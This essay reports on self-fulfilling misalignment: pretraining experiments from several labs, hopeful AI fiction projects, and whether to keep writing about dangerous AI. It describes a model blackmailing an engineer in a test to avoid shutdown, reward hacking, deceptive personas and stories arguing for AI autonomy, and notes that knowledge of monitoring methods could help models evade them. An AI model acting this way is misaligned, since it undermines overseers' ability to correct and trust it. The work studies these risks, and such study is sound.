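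In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, which advises organisations on communication, recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI for the public good. This makes sense if the problem with such stories is that they present harm as inevitable, since people have no reason to act against something that will happen regardless. But a warning can describe harm that people could still prevent. The prize-winning board game *The AI After Tomorrow*, for example, is frightening but gives its players four ways to contain the AI.

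A contest organiser could settle much of this dispute by testing the contest's own entries. The organiser might take one frightening film and one hopeful one, and make two versions of each, with and without a few minutes on what governments and viewers can do. Four groups would each watch one version, and a fifth would read something neutral about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes a similar baseline for AI experts, a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. The organiser would test everyone's understanding and opinions on the day and again a month later, and record who had used a link to contact a representative.

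With about 400 people in each group, the first test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. That difference is about half the size of the effects on closeness described above. The study would need to start with more people if many were likely to drop out before the second test. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50. At that rate, one session with 2,000 people would cost $33,000, about a third of what the Future of Life Institute paid in prizes for Keep the Future Human.

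## Can stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

People write contest entries and scenarios for other people, but the text may also end up in the training data of language models. Some researchers suspect that training on stories about treacherous AI makes AI systems more treacherous, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. If they are right, stories about trustworthy AI might do the opposite.

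### From a story to a behaviour

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a language model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in the text they give it. To predict well, the model has to learn how different kinds of characters behave. For example, butlers in detective stories are polite, and computers in thrillers often resist being switched off.

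Developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant, and it produces whatever its training makes likely for such a character. If most of the AIs in its training data resist being shut down, it may do so too. Developers try to prevent this with post-training, a later stage in which they reward helpful and harmless answers. The hypothesis therefore matters most in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

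According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. The persona came from Anthropic's own research on deception, probably because published transcripts of that research had got into the training data. The transcripts weren't fiction, but a story could presumably reach a model the same way.

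However, a resemblance between real and fictional AIs doesn't prove that the fiction caused the behavior. A science-fiction writer who commented on the article argued that both misbehave because staying switched on and gaining power help an AI achieve almost any goal. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the question, told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical". To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the training text about AI and keep the rest of the training the same.

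### Training the same model on different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. They trained the ordinary version on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. For a second version, they removed nearly everything about AI, along with text about other menacing non-human minds, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The filter removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

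Other versions were trained on all the ordinary text plus documents, written by language models, about AIs facing a dilemma. The AI did the right thing in one set of documents but not in the other. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, film plots and passages of science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text. One is an outline for a film in which an AI called Astra monitors another AI's code and chooses honesty over deception.

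To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each model 4,174 two-choice questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety, including AI 2027. In the question based on AI 2027, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The added text included documents matching 2,671 of the questions but none matching the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

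The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, the researchers had given every model the same post-training and told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
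| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs added only at the end of pretraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added only at the end of pretraining | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would produce, so it had hardly any preference for either answer. The rows where the added text came last support the hypothesis most clearly. About 500 million tokens were enough to make one model choose the misaligned answer about three-quarters of the time and another almost never.

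A model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model, which complicates the case for fewer frightening stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it. Adding the same kind of text at the end of pretraining did lasting harm, so timing seems to matter at least as much as content.

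The benefit of good examples carried over to the textbook questions, though these were still two-way choices about the same sort of dilemma. The added documents hardly changed the models' ordinary personality traits, such as agreeableness. They also failed to protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained each version only once and could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

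### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. One copy of the model received 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another the same amount about misaligned ones, and a third received neither. All three then learned to reason through math and programming problems, without any safety training.

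On the original two-way questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the one trained on neither. When the models carried out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model, which fits the odd result in the smaller models.

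Anthropic's results are more favourable to stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly on a failure in which Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude's safety training had been conversations, but in the test it had to act on its own using e-mail. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. A related test supports this explanation, since the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

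They therefore trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on fourteen million tokens of these stories significantly reduced bad behaviour in tests of this kind. A larger set, which also included documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and how the AI thought through them.

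Two differences may explain why Anthropic's results look so much better than OpenAI's. First, Anthropic found that the improvement from its documents survived later training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Second, Anthropic's most striking figure is for blackmail, which seems to suit the method: it was the only one of OpenAI's conversation tests on which good examples clearly beat bad ones. However, Anthropic also saw improvement on other tests, and its stories may simply have been better. Another laboratory could check this by using Anthropic's stories in OpenAI's procedure.

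Anthropic also found a more efficient method than stories. In another experiment, 3 million tokens of conversations in which an AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

### Stories written for machines

Aaron Silverbook's project Hyperstition produces hopeful AI fiction for training AI. Silverbook guessed in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that training sets contain about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of it. Language models can write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he estimated that he could double the amount of fiction about good AI for about $7,000. A $5,000 grant to Silverbook paid part of the cost of generating about a billion tokens.

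The project's first collection, which it announced in *Silicon Morality Plays*, has 5,000 novels that retell well-known plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil. The second collection has 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in which angelic beings help people in settings such as ancient Egypt and the Great Depression. The idea was to tell a model that it is one of these beings, and so avoid the bad reputation of AIs altogether.

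Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of story, and both did much worse than the short documents about dilemmas. The angelic stories did seem to help when the researchers told the model that it was one of the beings, as it then misbehaved less than the ordinary model. But they had also removed other text about AI from its training, which reduces misbehavior by itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

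Most of a long story is scenery, plot and other characters, while the short documents are almost entirely about what the AI does and why. The short documents also resembled the test questions more closely, which may be the main reason they did better. In *Special Persona Training*, Hyperstition's second progress report, the project's founder says he has become a bit more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape an AI's character. He suspects the stories would need more repetition to train a model well, even though they are already too repetitive for people to enjoy.

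Stories written by AI may also carry messages that nobody asked for. Hyperstition held a contest for AI-written fiction in 2026, and the writer Gwern noticed that many of the stories could be read as allegories about powerless AIs who deserve more autonomy. In his comments in the online discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, he said that most judges had missed this. Gwern may have read too much into the stories, but a developer who trains a model on thousands of AI-written stories to make it accept human control would want to know whether they carry this message.

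### How much text does a contest produce?

A full entry in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest had up to 3,500 words of answers, up to 2,000 words of stories and a timeline of 72 items. If each timeline item had 20 words, a full entry would be about 7,000 words, or 9,000 tokens. If all 144 teams had written that much, the contest would have produced about 1.3 million tokens. The smallest set of stories that Anthropic reports using was about eleven times as large, and the text that Tice and colleagues added throughout training was about 4,000 times as large. Even in the training text of their small model, the whole contest would make up about one token in 420,000.

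If all of the roughly 2,500 entries to the Future Vision XPRIZE, a film contest, included a full 12-page outline at 300 words a page, the outlines would total about 12 million tokens, nearly as much as Anthropic's smallest set. But a model can learn only from outlines that somebody publishes or gives to a developer.

Published entries could well be in some training data, but developers discard a lot of the text they collect, and most don't disclose what they keep. Anyone could search a public collection of training text for a distinctive invented word such as "Brightmoss", the life-extending medicine in the winning entry To Light. A match would show that the entry was in that collection, but not that it affected a model.

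Another problem is that worldbuilding entries are mostly about society and its institutions, with little about what an AI does when it could seize power or deceive somebody. A frightening entry may have more of this, but it is just as short.

A contest could contribute more by collecting dilemmas than by collecting finished stories. For each question, Tice and colleagues had language models write about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well. If 144 teams each supplied an original dilemma and explained the right choice, the same process would produce about 400,000 documents, or 300 million tokens, which is close to the amount OpenAI used. The teams' dilemmas would give the documents variety, but OpenAI's results give little reason to expect a large effect on realistic tasks.

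### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Some readers told AI Futures Project that publishing its scenario AI 2027 could bring about the misalignment the scenario warns of. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. It says Claude behaves mostly like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and not like the Terminator.

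They also cite a 2025 experiment in which Hu at Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents. The documents said Claude often engaged in reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing the task properly. Claude then engaged in reward hacking more often, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect. They expect post-training to become more important as companies use a larger share of their computing power for it.

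One reader replied that a model may still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations unlike those in its post-training. Anthropic later explained the blackmail in a very similar way, so this is a good objection. It is a reason for developers to cover more situations in post-training, and perhaps to add good examples to pretraining, but not a reason for people to write less about risk.

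The authors' strongest practical argument is that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and the arithmetic for contests supports this. A famous scenario adds somewhat more, because other people quote and discuss it. The authors also admit that a future AI might identify with the AI in their story if the story proved eerily accurate, though they don't expect it to.

Discouraging discussion of AI's dangers would do definite harm. Researchers who kept their warnings to themselves would lose the criticism of other experts, and voters and officials would know less about the danger. Models would have slightly less text about bad AIs to learn from, but that might not improve them.

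Developers can address the problem by leaving such text out of the training data, without restricting what people publish or read. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing it lowered average scores on general ability tests by only about one percentage point. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked better, even with all the frightening text left in. Developers could also label stories about harmful AI as bad examples during training, so that the model learns to recognise similar ones.

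Filtering may be most useful for texts that explain how researchers catch a misbehaving AI. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model without this information would have to work out for itself how to get round security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that gives it away. Contest organisers could put a standard label on entries about such methods so that developers can filter them out, but this would work only if developers agreed to do so.
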